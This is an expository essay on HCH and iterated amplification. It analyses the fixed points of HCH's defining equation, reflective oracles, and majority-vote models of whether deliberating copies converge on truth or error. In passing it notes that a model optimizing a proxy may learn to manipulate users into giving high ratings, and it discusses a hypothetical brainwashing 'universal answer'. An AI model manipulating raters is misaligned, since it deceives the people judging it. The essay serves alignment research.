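# Fixed points of HCH and iterated amplification: does idealized deliberation reach true answers?

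## What HCH and iterated amplification are

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. In it, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom has the same help, and so on without limit. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed HCH because he wanted a precise definition of what someone would conclude about a question if they thought it through properly. Iterated amplification is a method for training machine-learning models that is intended to approximate HCH.

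A model learns from a signal of how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that for many important tasks nobody can provide one, and this is the practical motive for iterated amplification. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but no single person can judge an economic policy, and waiting to see how it turns out takes years. Developers then tend to use a proxy such as user satisfaction, and a model that optimizes hard for the proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. A person helped by copies of themselves might judge well enough that no proxy is needed.

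### Considered judgment

Christiano's essay *Implementing our considered judgment* describes an earlier version of the idea. Someone receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it. They can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. They also have an oracle that immediately answers any other question Q′ with their own considered judgment, meaning whatever they would have written at the end of the same few days if they had started from Q′.

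The definition is circular, and deliberately so. Write J for the function that the oracle computes, and R[J] for the answers the person gives when they can call J. The function J reflects the person's considered judgment when

J = R[J].

Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium, because further reflection doesn't change the answers. An answer policy is a rule, such as J, that gives every question an answer (or a probability for each possible answer). It is a fixed point if the person reproduces it exactly while consulting it. At least one fixed point always exists, and there may be several.

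Chess shows how much the oracle can add. Suppose the person is asked whether White wins from some position. They list White's legal moves and ask the oracle whether White wins from each resulting position. If White wins from any of them, the answer is yes. If the board already shows checkmate, the person can answer without the oracle. If the oracle is right about the later positions, the person is right about the earlier one, so by induction the answers are right all the way back to the opening. The person only needs to know the rules and be careful about games that repeat positions.

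They do need to think of the method, though. As Christiano acknowledges, a four-year-old with the same oracle would still play terribly. He hopes that adults are past some threshold, meaning that they know to ask "How should I approach this question?" and, given a few days, have time to use the reply.

### One question, three levels

Christiano gave the now-standard definition of HCH in January 2016 and republished it as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A man named Hugh has a machine that answers each question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh therefore consults copies of himself, who consult further copies, and these consultations form a tree. H is the person at each point of the tree, a copy is one instance of H with one question and limited time, and a consultation consists of one question sent to another copy and the answer it returns.

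In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues break down the question of which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. The copy at the top asks three other copies which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. The copy with the cost question never sees the other two questions. It splits its own into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to trade money now against money later. A copy on the third level gets only the construction question, which is small enough to answer without help by finding comparable projects, looking up what they cost, and adjusting for the differences.

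Each copy then returns its answer to the copy that asked. The second-level copy combines the construction estimate with its other three answers and reports which design is cheaper overall. The copy at the top weighs that report against usefulness and risk, and picks a design. H makes value judgments in the same steps where it combines facts, such as deciding how many extra delays a cheaper system is worth.

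The recursion can end if Hugh answers what he can and passes on only smaller pieces of the question. If he instead hands the whole question to the machine, the simulated Hugh does the same. Richard Kennaway raised this problem in the comments under Christiano's post, and another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that this strategy builds an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. To split up a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might see that lemmas A, B and C would prove it. The copy working on A might want three smaller lemmas, and the copy given the first of those might find a proof. Copies can also report failure, or pass along a record of how the question has already been split, which would expose a circle where A depends on B, B on C, and C on A.

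A question is well-founded when all its chains of consultation end. Christiano conceded in the same discussion that for other questions, specifying H does not determine a unique HCH.

### Weak and strong HCH

In the original definition, now called weak HCH, each copy receives one question, returns one answer and cannot be consulted again. If the answer is unclear, the copy that asked can only start again with a new copy.

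Strong HCH, a later proposal of Christiano's, allows longer exchanges. Ought, a research organisation that later tested these ideas with people, explains how in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A copy of H can send a follow-up message to a copy it has consulted before, and the second copy replies from the state it had reached. That earlier state stays available, so the first copy can ask two different follow-ups from the same point.

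Pointers let copies work with objects too large to read in the time they have. A pointer is a label that stands for a large object, such as a list of a million items. Nobody can read that list in fifteen minutes, so a copy could not start sorting it if the question had to contain the whole list. With a pointer, the copy can pass the list on unopened, or open it and look at a little at a time. Ought notes that with recursion and pointers, the tree can carry out any computation, since each copy could perform a single step of a universal Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer).

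### The training loop

Nobody can run an infinite tree of people. Iterated amplification tries to get a similar result by building up a model, X, one layer at a time. Amplification means letting H answer questions with the help of many calls to the current model. Distillation means training a fast model to reproduce the answers of that combined system. The new model then becomes H's helper, and the loop repeats:

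Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Xₙ)).

At the start X answers at random, so H ignores it and answers the easy questions alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, X learns the harder answers, and so on. If distillation were perfect and H consulted X k times per question, X after n rounds would answer like a tree of 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ copies of H. The method is appealing because, in any round, H can produce a training answer by working on just one question and calling X k times.

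Christiano and colleagues cut the human work further. They record the subquestions H asks and how H combines the replies, train a second model, H′, to predict those decisions, and use H′ with X to generate most of the training data. In one of their test tasks, a permutation σ shuffles up to 64 items, and the question is where item x ends up after m shuffles. H can look up a single shuffle and knows the rule σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), with one extra shuffle when m is odd. Unaided, H can manage two or three shuffles. Once X has learned those, H and X together can manage four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and eventually 63. But the H in these experiments was a hand-written algorithm, so the results give no evidence about whether people can divide up messy real problems.

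Training also discards the decomposition, so the finished model X contains no tree and may reach its answers by quite different means from those H used.

For a prediction algorithm P, Christiano defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He warns that this is "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH, P would have to guess the output of an infinite tree, and nobody could check the guess. In HCHᴾ, P predicts what one person would say in one sitting after consulting P's own answers, including any errors in them. A developer can check that prediction by giving a person P's answers and seeing what they write. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to predict less well but to be easier to build. It can't be more capable than P, and he guessed it would probably be less capable. So even a proof that HCH gives good answers wouldn't show that HCHᴾ does.

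How well the predictor P works depends heavily on which questions it practises on. In the procedure from *Implementing our considered judgment*, the predictor answers alone 99% of the time. In the remaining 1%, the person also answers a practice question with the predictor's help, and the result is added to the log from which the predictor learns. If the practice questions were random strings, nearly all of them would be gibberish, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every meaningful question. To avoid this, Christiano proposes drawing the practice questions from the predictor's own forecast of what copies will ask.

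### The factored cognition hypothesis

All of this assumes that thinking can be divided into smaller tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates the assumption with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes to answer a question about a field of physics you've never heard of. Alone, you would probably fail. In the experiment, though, you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also get fifteen minutes each but run so fast that their answers appear at once. Each copy can delegate to 100 copies of its own, and so on. The factored cognition hypothesis is that many workers, each seeing only a small part of a hard cognitive task, can carry it out this way.

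Iterated amplification needs some version of it to be true. X improves only while H with several calls to X does better than X alone. The division of labour can be very wasteful and still help, since Christiano and colleagues say that ten agents together doing just 10% better than one is a useful training signal. But if no way of dividing the work helps, X stops improving and ends up as a fast imitation of what H can do in one sitting.

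A commenter called cousin_it asked Christiano to imagine dividing a problem across a tree of ten levels, with ten consultations per copy and one day of thinking each. Christiano said this was "in the ballpark" of what it would take to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and added that most people are less optimistic. Such a tree holds about 1.1 billion copies, which together do about three million years of work. But cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough for anyone to become fluent in calculus. The tree does plenty of thinking in total, so the dispute is over whether it can hold an understanding that no single copy has time to acquire.

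### Stable, endorsed, true

Someone who claims that HCH "works" might mean that its answers are stable, in that H would give the same answers again after consulting them. They might also mean that H would endorse the answers after seeing in full how the tree produced them, or that the answers are true.

A stable answer can be false even in chess. In some positions, best play repeats the same few moves forever, because whichever side departs from the cycle loses. The game is then a draw. But if every copy along the cycle says that White wins, each copy's answer follows correctly from the one it received, so no answer ever changes. The same is true if they all say that Black wins. *Implementing our considered judgment* warns that a cycle can take any value. Both answers are false, and H would reject either one on seeing the whole loop.

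Endorsement can fail to deliver truth as well. Christiano's example is the exact weight of Mars, on which considered judgment is accurate only if H has the relevant information or can collect it in a few days. If every reference book carried the same wrong figure, H would report it and stand by it, and so would a billion copies reading the same books. (For a question like which transit system is better, which turns partly on what H cares about, endorsement may be as close to truth as anyone can get.)

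In 1878, long before HCH, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), he later softened this view, describing truth as the ideal limit towards which endless investigation would tend, whether or not anyone reaches it.

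That sounds a lot like a fixed point, but Peirce required more of a true belief than that thinking stops there. In his 1878 essay *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, he says that thought ceases once it reaches belief, and that belief can be false. Some false beliefs are very durable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives cognitive biases as an example. On Peirce's account, a true belief has to hold up under all further inquiry, including observation. He argued that investigators who start from different opinions end up at the same one because the final conclusion depends entirely on what they observe. His later work also linked truth to what people would believe if they found the right method of inquiry, according to Atkins (2018) in *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion*.

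Consulting copies of H does not by itself add observations, though H may look things up or run an experiment in the time allowed. Apart from what they learn this way, the copies share the same memories and blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among Peirce's investigators. This matters less in mathematics, where copies can check a proof without observing the world.

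### Three ways to read HCH

People who argue about HCH are often answering different questions. In *Epistemology of HCH*, Adam Shimi sorts the arguments by what they take HCH to be. He first sets aside the view that HCH explains a natural phenomenon, since there are no natural examples of enlightened judgment to check it against.

HCH can be a philosophical abstraction, intended to capture what people mean by enlightened judgment. The question is then whether it fits their intuitions, such as the intuition that enlightened judgment should draw on many perspectives and shouldn't change without new information. As an example of an argument at this level, Shimi adapts one that Joe Collman made about AI debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. A sufficiently altruistic H might ignore the question and send back something more valuable, such as a cure for a cancer. If so, a quality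 that people would want in H makes HCH worse at answering their questions.

HCH can also be seen as an intermediate alignment scheme, more specific than an ideal but not yet a program anyone could run. People who treat it this way assume that HCH is the right target and ask how closely a real system could approach it, and with how few resources. Shimi puts Ought's experiments in this category. They test whether people can divide up a task, and he warns against judging them by what they show about whether HCH is aligned with H.

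Finally, HCH can be a model of computation, with a Turing machine or an idealized oracle in place of the person. Evan Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* places amplification with weak HCH at EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time, and amplification with strong HCH at R, the class of all problems a computer can decide. Such results show what the structure can compute if H plays its part correctly, but a person who is tired or short of time may not. Shimi also cites Abram Demski's comparison of HCH with logical induction, a formal method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. Demski saw no reason to expect HCH to have the same guarantees of rationality by default. He suggested that an assumption about H might supply some of them, for instance that people who deliberate eventually notice and fix any set of bets on which HCH would be certain to lose.

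## The equation that defines HCH and how many solutions it has

Because its definition is circular, HCH works like an equation with an unknown in it. Let A be an answer policy that uses probabilities, and let F(A) be the policy that H follows when H can consult A. For a question q, F(A)(q) contains the chance of each answer H might write, if every question q′ that H sends out gets a reply drawn at random from A(q′). HCH is then an answer policy for which

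A = F(A).

This is Christiano's equation J = R[J] with probabilities added. F includes everything about H, such as what H knows, how H splits up questions and which mistakes H makes. The equation may have more than one solution, so even a complete description of H may not determine what HCH answers. The worked examples and the proofs about F below are new derivations from textbook theorems, not results from Christiano's posts.

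### Four small questions

Suppose H is asked to add up a list of numbers. If the list has one number, H writes it down. H splits any longer list in half, sends each half to a copy, and adds the two replies. Now take any policy A, even one that answers every question wrongly. F(A) is right about lists of one number, which H answers alone. Each further application of F doubles the length of list that is summed correctly, so after seven applications every list of up to 64 numbers has its correct sum. Applying F doesn't change a solution, so a solution must already have all these sums right, and there can be only one. If H makes consistent mistakes, such as always adding 7 and 5 to get 13, there is still exactly one solution, but some of its sums are wrong.

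Next, suppose H passes a yes-or-no question to the machine unchanged and copies the reply, which is the strategy behind Vaniver's infinite tower. If the machine outputs yes with probability x, so does H, and the equation is x = x. Every number from 0 to 1 solves it, so the machine could output yes always, never, or 37% of the time.

A contrary H asks the machine the same question and gives the opposite answer. If x is the probability that the machine says yes, the equation becomes x = 1 − x. The only solution is x = ½, a machine that flips a fair coin, so no definite answer solves the equation. Repeatedly replacing the machine with H consulting it doesn't lead to ½ from any other starting point. A machine that starts at "always yes" alternates between that and "always no", and one that starts at 30% alternates between 30% and 70%.

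In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it raised a more worrying case. HCH might return a "universal answer", a text U that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning U. If H consults the machine at least once on every question, then answering U to everything is a solution, because H reads U and writes U. cousin_it also imagined an HCH irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. A copy that hears this from every other copy could pass it on without having seen a proof.

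The commenter asked what the full set of fixed points looks like, and whether an approximation to HCH would end up at the right one. Christiano's concession about questions that aren't well-founded was a reply to this question. He added that if one of the solutions is bad, someone has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

In practice H would answer some questions without consulting anyone, and then U can't take over completely. Some invented numbers show how far it can get. Suppose that half the time H answers a question correctly alone, and that otherwise H sends three similar questions to copies. H returns U if any of the three replies is U, and the correct answer if none is. If u is the share of answers that are U, then

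u = ½(1 − (1 − u)³).

One solution is u = 0, since nobody can catch U if nobody sends it. Another is u = (3 − √5)/2, or about 38%. Both solutions describe the same person H with the same habits.

### Why at least one solution exists

H reads and writes messages of limited length in limited time, so it is reasonable to assume that there are finitely many questions and answers, and that H makes at most k consultations per question. An answer policy is then a finite list of probabilities. The set of these lists is convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies is also a policy, and compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its boundary.

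F is continuous on this set because every probability in F(A) is a polynomial in the probabilities in A. A session consists of the questions H sends, the replies H gets, and H's final answer. Its probability is the chance that H behaves this way given those replies, multiplied by the chance of each reply. H's behaviour given the replies doesn't depend on A, and the chance of each reply is one of the numbers in A. Each probability in F(A) is therefore a sum over finitely many sessions, with at most k of these numbers multiplied together in each term. Since F maps this compact, convex, finite-dimensional set into itself, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that F(A) = A for at least one A in the set, so HCH has at least one solution.

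For a single yes-or-no question, we can plot H's probability of answering yes against the machine's, with both running from 0 to 1. If the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, and each meeting point is a solution. The contrary H's curve meets the diagonal once, at one half. The curve for the H who repeats the machine is the diagonal itself, so every point on it is a solution.

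The proof requires that answers can be random, since the contrary H has no solution otherwise. It also requires that H sees only sampled replies. Suppose H could read the machine's exact probability of yes, and said no if it was ½ or more and yes otherwise. The curve would then jump from top to bottom at ½ without touching the diagonal, so the equation would have no solution.

### When there is only one solution

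The equation has exactly one solution if there is some number c below 1 such that H makes at most c consultations on average, whatever the question and whichever policy H consults.

The proof compares two policies, A and B. If we draw an answer to the same question from each, and arrange the draws so that they agree as often as possible, the chance that they differ is the total variation distance between their answer distributions. Let d be the largest such distance over all questions.

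We can give two identical copies of H the same question and the same coin flips, but let one consult A and the other consult B. We can also arrange the replies so that they agree as often as possible. The copies do the same thing until they first get different replies. Each consultation has at most a chance d of separating them, and they make at most c consultations on average, so the chance that they ever separate is at most cd. If they never separate, they write the same answer, so the distance between F(A) and F(B) is at most cd. If A and B are both solutions, then F(A) = A and F(B) = B, so d ≤ cd. Because c is below 1, d must be zero, and A and B are the same policy.

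A map that shrinks all distances like this is called a contraction, and applying it repeatedly converges to the solution from any starting point. After n rounds, the distance to the solution is at most cⁿ times the starting distance, so with c = 0.8, at most about 1% of it remains after twenty rounds.

A similar result holds for generative models retrained on their own output. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) studies repeated retraining in which people pick from a pool of candidate outputs, and the next model learns from a mix of their picks and data from a fixed reference source. With a finite pool and a large enough share of reference data, retraining is a contraction in total variation and has a single fixed point. The reference data correspond to the answers that H writes without help. Because they don't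 depend on the previous model, including enough of them makes retraining converge to the same distribution from any starting model.

The equation can have more than one solution even if H makes only one consultation on average. For example, if H just passes the question on, every policy is a solution. But the equation can also have a single solution when H averages more than one consultation, as H does when adding up a long list.

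A refinement of the proof also covers addition. It assigns each question a weight and divides the distance on that question by the weight. The proof then requires the total weight of the questions H sends out to be less, by some fixed proportion, than the weight of the question H received. If a list of n numbers has weight n², its two halves together have about half the weight of the whole list, so they meet this condition. A copy could consult ten others if their questions had low enough weights. Richard Kennaway informally suggested something similar in the comments under Christiano's post. He proposed that Hugh should only ask about questions that are "smaller" in some well-ordered sense, and do the rest of the work himself.

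It is hard to say what makes one real question smaller than another. The cost of building a transit line is clearly a smaller question than which of two transit systems is better. But Christiano also hopes that H will ask "How should I approach this question?", which may well be harder than the original question. The copy of H who receives it could then ask how to approach that question, and so on. A record of the questions already asked would catch a circle, but it wouldn't stop this chain, because the chain never returns to an earlier question.

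Yablo's paradox, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-reference, has this shape. It is an infinite sequence of sentences, each of which denies the truth of all the later ones. No sentence refers back to itself, even indirectly, yet the sentences can't all be consistently labeled true or false. The contradiction arises only because each sentence refers to infinitely many others, which H has no time to do. If each sentence refers to finitely many later ones, consistent values exist. So if HCH has endless chains without circles, it may have more than one solution, but it will still have at least one.

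A designer could force every chain to end by attaching a budget to each question. A copy with budget n can send out only questions with budget n − 1, and a copy with budget 0 has to answer alone. That leaves one solution, but the answer may depend on the budget. If the contrary H says no with a budget of 0, it says yes with 1, no with 2, and yes with 3. Cutting off consultations at random also works, but if H normally makes ten consultations per question, more than 90% of them have to fail for the proof to apply.

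### Starting from no answer

When there are several solutions, one is a more natural choice than the others. To find it, we add "no answer" to the possible outcomes, start with the policy A₀ that gives no answer to any question, and apply F repeatedly, so that A₁ = F(A₀), A₂ = F(A₁) and so on. We assume that H waits for replies and writes nothing if a reply never comes. A₁ then contains the answers that H can give alone, and A₂ adds those that need one level of copies below H. In general, the probability that Aₙ gives to an answer is the chance that the question's tree finishes within n levels and returns that answer.

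These probabilities never fall from one round to the next, because an H who waits never has to take back an answer when more replies arrive. They can't rise above 1, so they approach a limit, L. Since F is continuous, L is a solution.

L is also the least solution, meaning that every other solution gives each answer at least as much probability as L does. Let B be any solution. A₀ gives every answer probability zero, so B gives each answer at least as much probability as A₀ does. Applying F to both preserves this inequality, and it turns A₀ into A₁ but leaves B unchanged, so B also gives each answer at least as much probability as A₁ does. Repeating this step extends the result to A₂ and every later stage, and therefore to their limit, L. Computer scientists use the same construction for programs that flip coins and call themselves. In *Upper bounds for Newton's method on monotone polynomial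 systems* (2013), the probability that such a program ever finishes is the least solution of a system of polynomial equations, x = P(x).

So L contains only answers from trees that finish. It includes the answer to every sum, but no answer for the H who repeats the machine or for the contrary H. In the example with U, L gives the correct answer 62% of the time and no answer the other 38%. The solution with U is also correct 62% of the time, and U accounts for the other 38%, where the trees never finish.

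Saul Kripke's theory of truth has the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* explains that Kripke starts with a truth predicate that applies to nothing, then adds true and false sentences in stages until a further stage changes nothing. The result is the smallest fixed point, and he calls the sentences in it grounded. There are many other fixed points (Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues, *Notes to Liar Paradox*, 2026), which can contain ungrounded sentences.

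The logician Melvin Fitting contrasts the liar ("This sentence is false") with the truth-teller ("This sentence is true"). The liar has no ordinary truth value in any of Kripke's fixed points. The truth-teller is true in some, false in others, and has no value in the smallest fixed point. The H who repeats the machine's answer is like the truth-teller, and the contrary H is like the liar, except that HCH also allows a coin flip as an answer.

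The argument for L fails if H has a clock. Suppose H waits an hour for a reply and then writes "probably not". H may change that answer in a later round when the reply arrives, so later rounds no longer just add to earlier ones. If the contrary H says yes after hearing nothing, the rounds alternate between yes and no forever. If the H who passes questions on says no after hearing nothing, the rounds settle on no only because that was H's default.

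Whether HCH itself has such a clock depends on how one reads the definition. H's working time is limited, but another commenter, Rafael Harth, pointed out that the scheme freezes time for H while the copies below are working. On that reading, H may wait forever, whereas a real system needs a deadline.

Training a predictor doesn't particularly favor L either, because the predictor usually starts from random outputs rather than "no answer". The training signal also can't distinguish between solutions, because developers train the predictor to match what H writes after consulting it, and every solution matches perfectly. With perfect training and an H who waits, the predictor will come to give the answers from trees that finish, whatever its starting point. Its other answers depend on where it starts. In the example with U, a model with no U among its first answers will never produce any. If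 1% of its first answers are U, the share is about 26% after ten rounds and 38% after twenty.

### Reflective oracles

The same kind of equation arises when programs predict one another. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other if they differ. If both players are programs and each can predict the other's choice exactly, no pair of definite choices is consistent.

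*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem with an oracle that can answer some questions at random. A program sends the oracle a probability p and another program M, which may call the same oracle. The oracle must return 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if that probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either, with any odds. An oracle is reflective if it meets these conditions for every M and p.

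In this setting, the liar is a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than p = ½, then outputs the opposite of the reply. The oracle can answer by flipping a fair coin, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. This is consistent because the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability equals p.

The H who looked at exact probabilities had no solution, but the same freedom provides one. H would now ask the oracle whether the probability of yes is above ½, and the oracle could randomize when it is exactly ½. In the picture with the square, this fills the jump in the curve with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal. Brouwer's theorem doesn't cover curves with vertical parts, but Kakutani's theorem extends it to maps that allow a convex set of values at a point.

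Fallenstein and colleagues' general proof uses two tables, one with the odds of every oracle reply and one with the chance that each program outputs 1. Each pair of tables determines a set of pairs that are permitted to come next. The proof shows that this set is always non-empty, closed and convex, and that a limit of permitted steps is itself a permitted step. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then implies that some pair is permitted to follow itself, and that pair describes a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) has a simpler version, without the original proof's option of fixing the oracle's answers to some questions in advance.

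There can be many reflective oracles. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose with the help of one always end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. They also prove that for each equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. For example, two drivers who only want to be on the same side of the road as each other have three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each flips a fair coin. Each equilibrium has its own reflective oracle, even the one with coin flips, which puts the drivers on different sides half the time.

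The paper also shows how to construct an oracle for a finite set of questions that refer only to one another. For n questions with at most B oracle calls each, it uses a game with n(2B + 1) players, and any Nash equilibrium of the game gives an oracle. Ten questions with at most three calls each would need 70 players.

Abram Demski's comparison of HCH with logical induction builds on these oracles, but he thinks an unrestricted one is too powerful to be a realistic model of HCH, because anyone who had one could ask for the output of any program, however long it ran. He instead uses a bounded reflective oracle, which limits how long each program runs and how large a tree of calls it can set off. HCH is then a simulated person who uses such an oracle only to ask about further simulations of the same person. Conversely, H can simulate a program that uses the oracle by carrying out its steps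 by hand and, whenever it calls the oracle about another program, asking a copy to simulate that program.

One reader of Demski's account suspected that a bounded oracle can answer questions only about programs that use smaller oracles. If so, every chain of calls ends, there is one solution, and a fixed-point theorem is unnecessary.

Whether that is right depends on the kind of bound. The forum post *resource limited reflective oracles* explains why there has to be some restriction on calls. If a program could set a new time limit with every call, it could simulate another program for n steps and then ask the oracle about itself with an exponentially longer limit. By repeating this it could learn the output of any program that halts, however long it takes. The post's remedy is that no call may have a larger bound than the program that makes it. Equal bounds are still legal, as they are in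 the definition in *bounded oracle induction*, so a group of programs can call one another in a circle and the oracle's replies have to form an equilibrium. (A commenter noted that the existence proof for these oracles wasn't yet rigorous, but expected it to go through.)

Demski's limit on the size of the tree can have the effect the reader described. If a copy with a budget of 1,000 consultations has to divide what is left among the copies it consults, the budgets shrink at every level and any circular chain of consultations eventually ends. A time limit on each copy isn't enough to end the chain, because each copy could take one minute to pass the question to the next, and this could go on forever.

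## When repeated consultation settles on truth and when on error

When the equation that defines HCH has several solutions, the starting answers can decide whether repeated consultation reaches a true one or a false one. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how.

### A majority of three

A copy of H faces a yes-or-no question. With probability e, the copy judges the question alone and is right with probability q. Otherwise it puts the same question to three independent copies one level down and reports the majority answer. If each of those three is right with probability p, at least two of them are right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which equals 3p² − 2p³. The accuracy one level up is therefore

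p′ = (1 − e)(3p² − 2p³) + eq.

With e = 0.1 and q = 0.6, accuracy has three fixed points, at about 0.07, 0.47 and 0.95. The lowest and highest are attractors, so nearby accuracies move towards them with each level of consultation. The middle one is a threshold, and small departures from it grow by about a third at each level. If the bottom copies are right 60% of the time, the next three levels are right 64%, 70% and 76% of the time, and the seventh level up reaches 95%. If the bottom copies of the same person are right only 45% of the time, accuracy falls, slowly at first, to about 8% after fourteen levels.

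The least solution keeps only the answers from trees that finish. With these numbers, only about 10% of trees finish, so the least solution doesn't settle the matter.

If copies judge alone more often, the false attractor disappears. The table keeps q at 0.6 and changes e.

| How often a copy judges alone | False attractor | Threshold | True attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 49% | 98% |
| 10% | 7% | 47% | 95% |
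| 20% | 22% | 39% | 90% |
| 30% | none | none | 82% |
| 50% | none | none | 68% |

The change comes when e is just under 22%. Above that, fresh judgments enter the tree often enough to pull it out of any shared error. But they also lower the best accuracy, because a copy who judges alone is right 60% of the time and gives up a majority vote that would have done much better. Once e reaches one third, there is a single fixed point whatever the value of q. (The general test based on the average number of consultations would guarantee this only for e above two thirds.)

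These results assume that H alone is right more than half the time. If q is 0.4, the pattern reverses. With e = 0.1, the attractors are at 5% and 93%, and the threshold is at 53%. With e = 0.3, the only fixed point is at 18%, so independent judgment now removes the true attractor.

If the bottom copies answer alone, the starting accuracy is q. The tree then always moves further in the direction H already leans, so an H who is right 60% of the time ends up at 95%, and one who is right 40% of the time ends up at 5%.

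q is defined for a single question, so its average over many questions can mislead. Suppose H is right 90% of the time on half of all questions and 30% on the other half, averaging 60%. With e = 0.1, the tree raises accuracy on the first half to 99% and lowers it on the second to 3%. Its overall accuracy is about 51%, lower than H's 60% alone.

### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is decomposition. Every copy gets the same question, whereas H is supposed to split a question into different, easier ones. If the question is to sum a long list, for example, the splitting ends in questions that H answers correctly without help, so the starting answers don't matter.

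As a crude stand-in for this, suppose the copies at the bottom get pieces so easy that they are right 99% of the time. Even if q is only 0.4 for the copies above them, accuracy starts well above the 53% threshold and settles at 93%. Decomposition can therefore lead to the right answer on a question that H would usually get wrong. But it can't when e is 0.3, because H then overrules the other copies too often with bad judgments.

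The model also reduces each reply to a vote. Real copies would send reasons, and a single good reason can outweigh two wrong votes. Take the extreme case in which H recognizes the correct answer whenever at least one of the three replies contains it, as H might with a short proof. The equation becomes

p′ = (1 − e)(1 − (1 − p)³) + eq.

With e = 0.1 and q = 0.4 this has one solution, at 94%, and every starting point leads there. It is the mirror image of the brainwashing text U, which took over whenever one of three replies contained it. So a great deal depends on whether the right answer to a question is easy to recognize or merely popular. (The model's copies also make their mistakes independently, which copies of one person would not.)

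### Majority gates and groups of language models

The same mathematics arose in the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann studied how to build reliable computers from unreliable parts. He introduced a gate that outputs the majority of its three inputs. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) reconstructs his analysis and shows that the gate can control noise only if its error rate is below a limit. The limit follows from the model above. A copy that flips a coin whenever it judges alone acts like a gate with error rate e/2. Two attractors exist only if e is below one third, so the gate's error rate must be below one sixth.

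Von Neumann wanted two stable states because a computer has to store a 0 as reliably as a 1. *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (2010) finds that layered circuits of majority gates can carry one bit through any number of layers if the noise is low enough, and that the stable state a circuit reaches depends on which side it starts. In a tree of deliberating copies, this is a problem because the tree preserves a false starting answer just as well as a true one.

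The closest measured case comes from groups of language models. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, studied groups of 32 agents, in which each agent reads some of the others' messages and then judges whether a claim is true. Fukushima first tested a single agent, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on random mixtures of messages in 31,824 separate queries. Its probability of choosing the correct answer followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the messages for each side and on the agent's bias before reading any.

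Fukushima used this curve to derive a map from the share of agents who are right in one round to the share who are right in the next. Like the majority model, the map can have a wrong consensus and a correct one, separated by an unstable threshold. It predicted that the wrong consensus would disappear if agents read fewer than 6.4 of their 31 possible sources on average. Reading less acts like a larger e, because it leaves more of the decision to the agent's own judgment.

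The prediction failed in 1,414 trials with assigned starting opinions. The correct side won less than half the time from every starting point, and only 28% to 45% of the time when three quarters of the agents began with the right answer. Fukushima traced the failure to the bias. On the claims used in the group trials, the agent leaned further towards the wrong side than it had on average in the earlier tests. When he put in the measured bias for each claim, the same map reproduced the results. He also reversed the wording of the claims and found that the agents favored whatever a claim asserted, whether or not it was true.

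On a second 8-billion-parameter model, the thresholds appeared where the method predicted, and a calibration on eight claims matched the outcome in 15 of 16 conditions. Fukushima detected no bias towards assertions in a 70-billion-parameter model, so this bias may be a weakness of small models. The dependence on an agent's leaning before it reads anything is more general and corresponds to q in the majority model.

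Fukushima also examined whether reasons count for more than votes, using public logs from 6,400 other groups built on four different models. He compared how far messages on the correct side and messages on the wrong side moved the agents who read them. For GPT-4o-mini, the ratio of the correct side's effect to the wrong side's was 1.055, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.996 to 1.114. He could not distinguish the ratio from 1 in any of the four models, so correct messages had no detectable advantage in persuasion. However, he asked his own agents for snap judgments, and H would have time to check an argument.

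### What repeated training converges to

Several recent proofs about systems that train on their own judgments more readily establish that the process settles than that it settles on the truth.

*SIMIT* (2026) concerns models of images and text that keep training while in use. One possible reward goes only to the answer that most of the model's own attempts agree on. If that answer is wrong, training lowers the probability of the correct answer below its starting value. In the simplest version, where the reward and the reference model are fixed, this probability drops once and further updates don't lower it again. If the model's attempts are concentrated on one answer, that answer is also likely to remain the majority in every round despite random variation in sampling, whether it is right or wrong.

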